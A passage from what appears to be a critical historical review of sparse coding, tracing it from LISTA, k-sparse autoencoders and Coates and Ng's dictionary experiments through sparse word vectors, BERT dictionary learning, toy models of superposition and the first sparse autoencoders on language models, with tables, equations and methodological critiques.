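| One pass, trained soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 steps to match a single step of LISTA with 100 atoms, and 35 steps with 400. The advantage holds only for small numbers of steps, and LISTA is not guaranteed to approach the exact code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for.

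More accurate codes improved recognition only a little. Gregor and LeCun also trained a solver that updates one weight at a time, and used its codes to classify MNIST digits. The error was 1.66% with a single pass, 1.42% after ten competitive steps and 1.33% with exact codes, which took about 18 times as much computing as the ten steps. They regard differences below 0.1 percentage points on MNIST as insignificant, so ten steps were practically as good as an exact search. According to *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference*, how best to combine a fast encoder with repeated correction in multilayer models is still an open question.

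### Early sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder does without the search even during training. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and here a constraint keeps most of its internal units inactive. Ng's lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder* (2011) explain a version whose units have outputs between 0 and 1. For each unit, the notes add this penalty to the reconstruction error:

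ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

Here ρ̂ is the unit's average activity over the training set, and ρ is a small target such as 0.05. The penalty is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. An autoencoder with 100 units, trained on 10 × 10 pixel patches, learned edges at various positions and angles. Students in Ng's deep learning course at Stanford had to program a sparse autoencoder as their entry assignment. According to the notes, this simple version could not compete with the best hand-designed features in computer vision, though more sophisticated versions often could.

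The penalty controls each unit's average activation over the whole dataset, so it does not ensure that any particular patch has a sparse code. If all 100 units were fully active for the same 5% of patches and silent for the rest, the penalty would be zero, but the codes for that 5% would be completely dense.

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, raised this objection and replaced the penalty with a limit of k active atoms per input. Their network computes every atom's overlap with the input, keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the input from the values it kept. TopK autoencoders later applied the same rule to language models, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites Makhzani and Frey's paper.

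The rule solves the brightness problem, since with k = 1 it picks the diagonal atom at any brightness. But it doesn't provide competition. For the signal (1.6, 1.2), the exact code is 0.7 of the horizontal atom and 1.5 of the diagonal. With k = 2, the rule picks these two atoms but uses their raw overlaps with the signal, 1.6 and 1.92, as coefficients. The resulting reconstruction, (2.75, 1.54), is too large because the atoms overlap and the code counts the shared part twice.

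Makhzani and Frey prove that a single pass finds the right k atoms if all the weights are positive and

kμ ≤ (smallest weight) / (2 × largest weight)

where μ is again the dictionary's coherence. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the limit is still 12 active atoms at best, and it falls to three if the weakest is a quarter as strong as the strongest. Makhzani and Frey go on to argue that an autoencoder that converges must have learned a dictionary with low enough coherence. This does not follow, because their theorem shows that low coherence is sufficient for success, not that it is necessary.

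Makhzani and Frey also found a problem that recurred in later autoencoders. When k was small, a few units were selected early in training, and the others were never selected and so never learned. They called these "dead" units. On MNIST, they addressed the problem by starting with k = 100 and gradually reducing it to 15 over the first half of training. The resulting codes gave better classification than several other feature-learning methods, both on MNIST and on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

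### Coates and Ng separate the dictionary from the encoder

By 2011, sparse coding regularly produced better features than clustering, but it was unclear whether the advantage came from its dictionaries or its encoder. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) tested the two separately by pairing each dictionary with each encoder.

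Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each dictionary had 1,600 atoms for patches of 6 × 6 pixels, or 108 numbers per patch. They coded a patch at every position, averaged the codes over each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. Two of the dictionaries involved no learning. One consisted of patches drawn at random from the training images, and the other of random noise. These are the percentages of photographs classified correctly in cross-validation, with the best settings for each pair:

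| Dictionary | One atom per patch | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 68.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Clustering | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Sparse coding | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, up to 10 atoms | 70.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

Switching from an encoder that uses one atom per patch to sparse coding raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.3 points with every dictionary. With the sparse coding encoder, a dictionary learned by sparse coding scored only 1.9 points higher than random patches. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary did no better than random patches. On the separate test set, random patches with a soft threshold encoder scored 79.1%, slightly above the 78.8% for using sparse coding both to learn the dictionary and to encode.

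Learning the dictionary also made little difference on two other datasets. On a difficult version of NORB, with the sparse coding encoder, random patches reached 95.0% accuracy and a learned dictionary reached 94.1%. On Caltech 101, where the atoms represented standard image descriptors instead of pixels, both reached 72.6%.

The soft threshold was less reliable. With the learned dictionary it reached 67.7% on Caltech 101, but 70.1% when Coates and Ng adjusted the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 units stayed active. A fixed threshold had the same weakness with the dimmed signal. They attributed the remaining gap to having only 30 labels per category, and confirmed on CIFAR-10 that sparse coding beat the threshold when labels were scarce and matched it when they were plentiful.

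These experiments show that when the dictionary was large, learning the atoms added little to classification accuracy over using random patches from the data. The choice of atoms still mattered, since a dictionary of random noise scored 4.5 points below the learned one on CIFAR-10, even with the sparse coding encoder. Random patches are a strong baseline because they already contain the edges and textures of real photographs. With about 15 atoms per input dimension, there is probably an atom close to almost any patch. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries.

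These results also do not show whether the learned atoms were the true components of the images. A linear classifier can combine thousands of units in any way that separates the categories, so it can work without one unit per cause. For the same reason, high accuracy with a learned dictionary was never good evidence that its atoms were meaningful.

### The move to supervised learning

Classification accuracy also determined whether researchers kept using the method. Coates and Ng's best result on CIFAR-10 was 81.5%, using 6,000 atoms learned by clustering. This was only a percentage point higher than the result of a deep network by Cireşan and colleagues, which had learned all its layers from labelled images.

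In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a much larger network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. On the 2010 ImageNet test, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 17.0% of images, compared with 28.2% for an earlier system built on sparse coding.

ImageNet removed much of the reason for learning features without labels. Coates and Ng had found that sparse coding clearly outperformed a simple threshold only when labels were scarce, and ImageNet had over a thousand labelled images per category. Supervised training could also adjust every layer of a network to reduce classification errors, whereas a dictionary trained for reconstruction includes atoms for any common pattern, even one that does not help distinguish a cat from a dog. As labelled datasets and computing power grew, most vision researchers stopped learning sparse dictionaries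 as a separate step.

The new networks still used the simple encoder. Their standard unit, the rectified linear unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a learned constant and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. When the constant is negative, this is the positive half of the soft threshold that Coates and Ng had tested.

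## From word vectors to superposition, 2015 to 2022

While vision researchers were giving up sparse dictionaries, researchers in natural language processing took them up for a different reason. Their word vectors already worked well, and they wanted to know what the vectors contained. A program computes a word's vector, usually a list of 50 to 300 numbers, from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Some directions in the vector space have a clear meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But the individual numbers in a vector generally can't be interpreted, and each word has only one vector, however many senses it has.

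A word like "tie" can refer to clothing or to a drawn match. If its vector is a sum of directions, one for each sense, it has the form that sparse coding assumes, because each word has only a few senses and the language has far more senses than a word vector has coordinates.

### Making word vectors readable

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding with an L1 penalty to four published sets of word vectors. The dictionaries had 500 to 3,000 atoms, which was 10 to 20 times the length of the original vectors, and more than 90% of the weights in the resulting codes were zero. The researchers used the codes in place of the vectors on seven tasks, including rating how similar two words are, judging whether a film review is positive, and sorting questions by type. The average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. Two simpler ways of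 making the vectors sparse, which kept their original length, lowered the average to 69.0 and 69.8.

These comparisons don't show that the learned atoms caused the improvement. A linear classifier has more features to use when its input is ten times longer, and in Coates and Ng's experiments random image patches had done almost as well as learned atoms. Faruqui and colleagues did not test a dictionary of the same size with random atoms.

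They also tested readability with a word intrusion task. A judge sees five words, four that score highest on one coordinate and one that scores low, and has to pick the odd one out. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Three judges were right 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse codes, where guessing would give 20%. The test covered only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set, so it gives little evidence about the rest of a 3,000-atom dictionary.

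*SPINE* (2017), by Subramanian and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to compute each code instead of searching for it. It reports that its codes were easier to interpret than earlier ones in a large crowdsourced intrusion test. According to *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), the design builds on Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder and adds two terms to the reconstruction error to encourage sparse, interpretable codes.

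### Word senses as sums

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, explained why a word with several senses should have a vector that is a sum. They assumed that a text has a topic at each point, represented by a vector, and that words whose vectors lie close to the topic are more likely to appear. Under this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the vectors around it. Suppose that three quarters of the occurrences of "tie" refer to clothing and one quarter to drawn matches. The average over all occurrences is then three quarters of the clothing average plus one quarter of the sports average. A linear transformation preserves sums, so

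v(tie) ≈ 0.75 v(tie, clothing) + 0.25 v(tie, match)

To check this, Arora and colleagues made artificial words with two known senses. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one new word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the new word. The table gives the average cosine similarity between that vector and the predicted sum, where 1 means the same direction. SN is the same group's method for computing word vectors.

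| Pairs of words merged | GloVe vectors | SN vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The last row is an extreme case, in which they replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. For real words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The cosine between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. For a random vector and three random sense vectors in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.1.

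The formula alone does not reveal the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the vector for "tie". Arora and colleagues addressed this by coding all the words with one limited set of atoms, so that the clothing sense of "tie" has to share an atom with "jacket" and "shoe". They used K-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word. The five atoms for "tie" lie near "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two of a word's code are often wrong. Allowing more than five atoms per word mostly added atoms that matched no sense.

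They chose the number of atoms by running K-SVD from several random starting points. Most atoms from one run had a close match in another, and merging the two dictionaries gave one of about the same size. The image researchers had seldom reported this kind of stability check. They also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

For a test that people could take too, they collected 200 words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. The algorithm received a word and 20 descriptions, and had to pick the ones that described its senses. When it gave four answers, 65% of them were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native speakers of English. But 2,000 atoms are too coarse to separate all the senses of English words, so the algorithm also compared each description with the original word vector, and its score reflects both the atoms and that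 comparison.

The artificial words show that the vectors add, as the method assumes. Because the two vectors in each sum were known, the same words could also have shown whether K-SVD recovers them, but Arora and colleagues did not report such a test.

Olshausen applied dictionary learning to word vectors with Zhang, Chen and Cheung in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019). They learned a dictionary with non-negative weights and named the atoms after the words that used them most. They report that the atoms show the differences in meaning behind analogies such as the one with "king" and "queen", and that using them greatly improved scores on analogy tasks.

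### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, but the activations of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, depend on the surrounding text. Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) extended the method to these activations in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Olshausen and LeCun had earlier helped develop sparse coding and its fast encoders.

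Yun and colleagues studied BERT, a language model from 2018 with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a direction that appears at layer 2 may still be present at layer 10. They therefore learned a single dictionary for all the layers, using non-negative weights, an L1 penalty and the FISTA solver. They gave common words less influence on the atoms so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. Training took about two days on one graphics processor.

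They argued that linear probes, the usual method, can only check for properties that a researcher has already thought of, while a dictionary might reveal others. To find out what an atom represented, they looked, layer by layer, at the words in context that gave it the largest weights.

One atom responded to all senses of "left" alike in the input layer, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "the mob eventually left". Yun and colleagues tested this on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts hand-labelled by part of speech, by training a classifier to recognise the verb from the atom's weight alone. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger.

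The comparison favors the single-atom classifier, which learned one distinction for one word, while the taggers had to label every word. The result is still impressive for a single number, but the paper does not include a fairer comparison, such as a linear probe trained on the full 768 numbers for the same examples of "left".

Other atoms responded to patterns that spanned several words. For each of these, Yun and colleagues counted how many of its 200 strongest responses fitted their description of the pattern. These are some of the percentages:

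| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement with its conversion in brackets | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| An institution with its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| A list of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

High percentages are easier to get when the person writing the description has already seen the strongest responses, and the table doesn't cover weaker ones. Yun and colleagues ran a better test by writing new sentences for an atom they had labelled "consecutive adjectives". The atom's weight was 9.5 in a review that called an album's songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" and 0 in an unrelated sentence, which fits the label. But a run of neutral adjectives, "natural, smooth, rock, electronic", gave only 6.2, while deleting the first three adjectives from the original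 review gave 7.8. The atom seems to respond to the language of reviews at least as much as to adjectives in a row.

All of this evidence concerns which inputs activate an atom. Yun and colleagues did not change an atom's weight inside BERT to see whether the output changed, so they did not test whether BERT uses these directions.

### A small network that stores too many features

None of these papers explained why a network would mix many properties together. Interpretability researchers had suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks do this under some conditions. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic.

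"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) left the definition of a feature open. Defining a feature as any function of the input seemed too broad, and defining it as a property that people understand would exclude anything unfamiliar. The paper used a third definition, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and described this as slightly circular.

In their basic experiment, the features are simply the numbers in an artificial input x. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses n features into m numbers and then tries to restore them:

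h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and b contains a learned constant for each feature. The columns of W are the directions the network assigns to the features, so W serves as the dictionary. Training reduces the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, how the network stores the features depends on how rare they are. When all are always present, it stores the two most important at right angles and ignores the rest, much as PCA would. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

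If we remove the ReLU, extra features never pay. Up to details, the error of such a linear network is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, rises when their directions overlap. ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative interference for free when only one feature is present.

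For example, a network can store two features in one dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is present, with value 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. Without ReLU, the second output would be −0.7. If the second feature is also present, with value 0.5, then h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, so both are wrong. Superposition therefore works well here only if the two features seldom occur together.

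If each feature is present with probability p and both are equally important, the expected error of this arrangement (with b at zero) is p²/3. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second instead gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability p | Error, second feature ignored | Error, both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
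| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Storing both features is better than ignoring the second only when p is below this value. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of rarity and importance, and found fairly sharp borders between the regions where the network ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out b. He found that some of the transitions are smooth, and that when both features are common and important, the network may give them the same direction and confuse them. Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI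 reproduced the basic results.

The number of features a network stores can depend on the strength of weight decay as well as on rarity. Weight decay is a standard training setting that affects the size of the weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found this effect in a similar network with 1,000 features.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and at intermediate levels of sparsity a single layer contained both kinds of neuron, as real networks do. This supports the superposition hypothesis, but the toy data were designed to be sparse, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks.

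### What compressed sensing adds

The toy network faces the problem that compressed sensing studies, so Elhage and colleagues used results from that field to limit how much superposition is possible. The number of dimensions that is enough for recovery there, of the order of k log(n/k) when k of the n features are present, is in several settings also the minimum. In the toy model k is about (1 − S)n, so the condition becomes

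m ≥ C n(1 − S) log(1/(1 − S))

for some constant C. If we set C to 1 for illustration, 512 dimensions have room for about 11,000 features that are each present 1% of the time, or about 74,000 that are present 0.1% of the time. For a given rarity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. This is much slower than the number of nearly perpendicular directions, which grows exponentially.

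The limit applies to any recovery method, and the toy network uses a weak one. It has only one linear step and a ReLU, whereas compressed sensing allows a long search for each code. However, the network can learn its own directions and drop features that are not worth storing, which the usual theory does not allow.

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because of safety. Researchers who could list every feature in a model might be able to show that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to get such a list: train models without superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. They described the second as a fairly standard sparse coding problem, but a very large one, with perhaps millions of neurons, billions of tokens and a dictionary a thousand times larger than the layer.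 Researchers also wouldn't know in advance how many features to look for.

### The first sparse autoencoders aimed at superposition

In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried the second approach at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, starts with artificial activations built from known features. They tested whether a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on its code could find those features from the activations alone.

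The score, mean max cosine similarity, was the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest atom. The researchers trained many autoencoders with different penalties and dictionary sizes. Those with suitable settings recovered the true features, but some others failed. The success was contrary to some of the researchers' initial expectations, because the method was so simple.

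The score can be too high when features are similar. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), one atom halfway between them has a similarity of 0.95 with each, so the average is 0.95 even though the dictionary has merged two features into one.

The interim report's first attempt on a real model gave results that differed substantially from those on the artificial data. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again in *Minor sparse coding update*, using a tiny language model whose layers had 64 neurons, and the results looked more like those on the artificial data. The resemblance is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the atoms are the model's own features, because a real model's true features are unknown.

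### What these papers cited

The neuroscience cited in this work is mostly the original theory of sparse coding. Faruqui and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and Lewicki and Sejnowski's work on overcomplete dictionaries, along with a signal-processing paper by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov on recovering sparse codes from noisy data. The only neuroscience paper Arora and colleagues cite is also Olshausen and Field's from 1997, and for K-SVD they cite a software package rather than Aharon and colleagues' paper. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* cites both of Olshausen and Field's main papers, as well as Bell and Sejnowski. Yun and colleagues cite no neuroscience, and the only signal-processing paper they cite is the one that introduced FISTA.

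Elhage and colleagues cite the 1997 paper for the idea that natural features are sparse, and they also cite an article by Thorpe on local and distributed codes. They draw much more on compressed sensing, including work by Donoho, by Candès and Tao, and by several authors who proved lower bounds.

The papers by Faruqui, Arora and Yun and their colleagues cite none of the tests or criticisms of V1 models, such as Ringach's comparison of receptive field shapes or the ferret recordings of Berkes and colleagues. They also do not cite Coates and Ng's experiments with random dictionaries, and none of the three compares its learned atoms with random ones. A missing citation does not prove that the researchers were unaware of a result, and Olshausen, who co-wrote the BERT paper, certainly knew the debates about V1.

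## The first sparse autoencoders on language models, 2023

In autumn 2023, two teams tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models much more thoroughly than the Conjecture researchers had. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained SAEs on two small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a long study of a one-layer model. Both teams wanted to know whether the atoms of a learned dictionary are easier to understand than neurons, and whether those atoms affect the model's output as their apparent meaning suggests.

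### The equations

For an activation vector x, Anthropic's SAE computes a code f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the atoms, each of length 1. The vector b_d is a learned baseline that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back afterwards. The vector bₑ contains one number per unit of the code, and a negative number acts as a threshold. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

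‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

A latent is a unit of the code together with its atom. Both papers call this a "feature", but that word is better kept for a property that the language model itself represents.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace SAEs directly to the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field. The objective is almost the same as in 1996, but much else differs:

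| | 1996 model | Sparse autoencoders of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data item | A patch of a photograph | A language model's activations for one token |
| Finding the code | Units compete until their weights settle | One pass through an encoder |
| Weights | Positive or negative | Positive or zero |
| Evidence of success | Atoms resemble simple cells | People can describe the latents, and editing them has the expected effect |

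Anthropic tried several classical dictionary learning methods before choosing the SAE, partly because an SAE can train on billions of activations and partly because it worried that classical methods might be too strong. Their long searches might extract features that the language model cannot use, because each of the model's layers does little more than a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as such a layer. On this argument, the encoder's weakness, usually seen as a drawback of amortised inference, is an advantage. The argument is less convincing for deep models, where several layers could carry out several steps of a search.

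Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, so each latent detects exactly the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic let the two sets of weights differ. The three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show why this helps. With shared weights and no threshold, the horizontal latent responds with 0.6 when only the diagonal atom is present. If its encoder direction is (1, −0.75) instead, it responds with 0 to the diagonal atom and still responds with 1 to its own. The correction is imperfect, because when the horizontal and vertical atoms are both present with weight 1, the latent responds with 0.25 instead of 1.

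Anthropic found this pattern in its trained SAEs, where latents with similar atoms had encoder directions that tilted away from each other. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the main results on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

### How a language model writes and scores descriptions

Thousands of latents are too many to read through by hand, so both teams adapted a method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023). One language model reads texts in which a neuron is active and writes a short description of what activates it. A second model receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real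 activations.

Cunningham and colleagues applied it to each latent as follows:

1. Record the latent's activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and rescale them to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and give five of them to GPT-4, which writes a description.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, which predicts the activations on five other high-scoring fragments and five random ones.
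4. Compute the correlation over these ten fragments.

Half the test fragments are chosen from those that activate the latent most strongly. Most latents are inactive on most text, so ten random fragments would usually contain no activity to predict. But this choice makes the test easier, because a description can score well by separating strong activations from inactivity, even if it fails to predict intermediate activations.

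In the same month as Cunningham's paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a score can be badly misleading. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one fragment in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random fragments does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

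Huang and colleagues then tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI study. They wrote new sentences that fit each description and searched for text that activated each neuron. The neurons activated in 64% of the cases where their descriptions predicted they would. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, did not activate on a sentence about Thursday. The descriptions covered only half of the cases in which the neurons were active. Higher-scoring descriptions in this group were not more accurate, although a correlation would be hard to detect among scores that all lie between 0.8 and 1. Swapping a neuron's activation between inputs also had little or no effect on the model's answers.

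Bills and colleagues were describing neurons, which often have several unrelated meanings, so for many of them no short description could have been right. But the flaw in the scoring applies equally to latents. Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test that replaces a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations because the stricter test took too much compute.

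### Two small models and several baselines

Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, language models with about 70 million and 410 million parameters. They concentrated on the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, which has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many atoms as dimensions, and training one took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

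"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" compared the interpretability scores of 150 latents per layer with those of the same number of directions from PCA, ICA, the model's own coordinates and a random choice. The latents scored far higher than all four baselines in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents barely beat the baselines. Later latents may be less meaningful, or they may be harder to describe from the input alone because their role is to influence the next word. The model's own coordinates scored no better than random directions.

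The scores were modest even where the SAE outperformed the other methods. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which are in no particular order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second as "actions performed by a subject or object" and the third as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it.

Part of the SAE's advantage could have come from its threshold. A latent responds only when its overlap with the activations is large, whereas a PCA direction is active for every input on its positive side. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, limiting PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as an SAE typically used. This closed only a small part of the gap. They did not report the same correction for the random directions, so the study lacks a baseline like Olshausen and Field's, in which random atoms were also given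 a sparse code. But it does compare learned atoms with random ones, unlike the work on word vectors and BERT.

The causal test used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on this sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then moved chosen latents in the first run to their values from the second:

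x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

Here cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are latent j's activations in the original and altered sentences, dⱼ is its atom, and the sum covers only the chosen latents. The edit adds a difference to the true activations, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct does not change. An algorithm ordered the latents by how much each moved the model's predictions towards those for the altered sentence.

At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing SAE latents brought the model's predictions as close to the target as editing PCA components did, with fewer and smaller changes. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty lacked this advantage, so the advantage did not come from the autoencoder's form alone. But the sparsest dictionaries captured less of the difference between the two sentences, so they could not bring the predictions as close as the others could, however many latents the researchers edited.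 The test covered one simple behaviour and compared the autoencoders with only one other method, PCA.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic chose the smallest language model that contains a layer of neurons, with one attention layer followed by 512 neurons. The model was simple enough that researchers could calculate roughly how each latent changes the probability of each next token. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 atoms.

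Some latents stopped responding to any input during training, like Makhzani and Frey's dead units. Anthropic restarted them four times, pointing each one at an activation vector that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents were never active on 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Anthropic left both groups out of its evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues had a worse problem when they applied their SAEs to neurons instead of the residual stream. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, so the working dictionary was no longer overcomplete.

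One of the latents that Anthropic studied in detail responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share rises to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the latent is barely active. A description based only on the strongest examples would have missed that the weakest activations are mostly on other text.

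Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Fixing it at its highest value made the model continue a list of numbers with text that fitted the label. These effects are good evidence that the model uses this direction, because the SAE's training never involved the model's output. No single neuron matches the latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons each contribute substantially to the atom.

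The Arabic latent is not active on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another latent is active instead. Anthropic acknowledged that it chose this and the other detailed examples because a simple program could identify their subject, which is not true of most latents.

### Ratings and a model with shuffled weights

To judge typical latents, one of the paper's authors, who was the only rater, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he saw examples from across the whole range of activation, not just the strongest. He gave points for how confident and specific his interpretation was, and for how well it fitted the examples and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The median rating, out of 14, was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, so he usually could not even guess what a neuron represented.

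Anthropic's language model Claude also predicted activations more accurately for latents than for neurons in a version of the automated test that sampled the whole range of activations. In a separate test, Claude used a description of a latent or neuron to predict whether a given token would plausibly come next. Its accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

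SAEs could also produce readable latents because text itself has structure, regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, Anthropic shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. When Claude predicted the latents' activations, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the original.

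Many of the shuffled model's latents responded to one particular token every time it appeared, which made them easy to describe and predict. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher. The trained model also did better in the human ratings and in the test of latents' effects on next tokens, where the shuffled model scored at chance. High automated scores for activations are therefore no evidence that an SAE has found anything a model learned, and effects on output are much better evidence. Later researchers used randomised transformers to test this more widely.

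### Two models and splitting latents

Anthropic trained a second model that differed only in its random starting values and some resulting choices in training, and learned a separate dictionary for it. For each latent in the first dictionary, the researchers found the latent in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic latent's best match had a correlation of 0.91.

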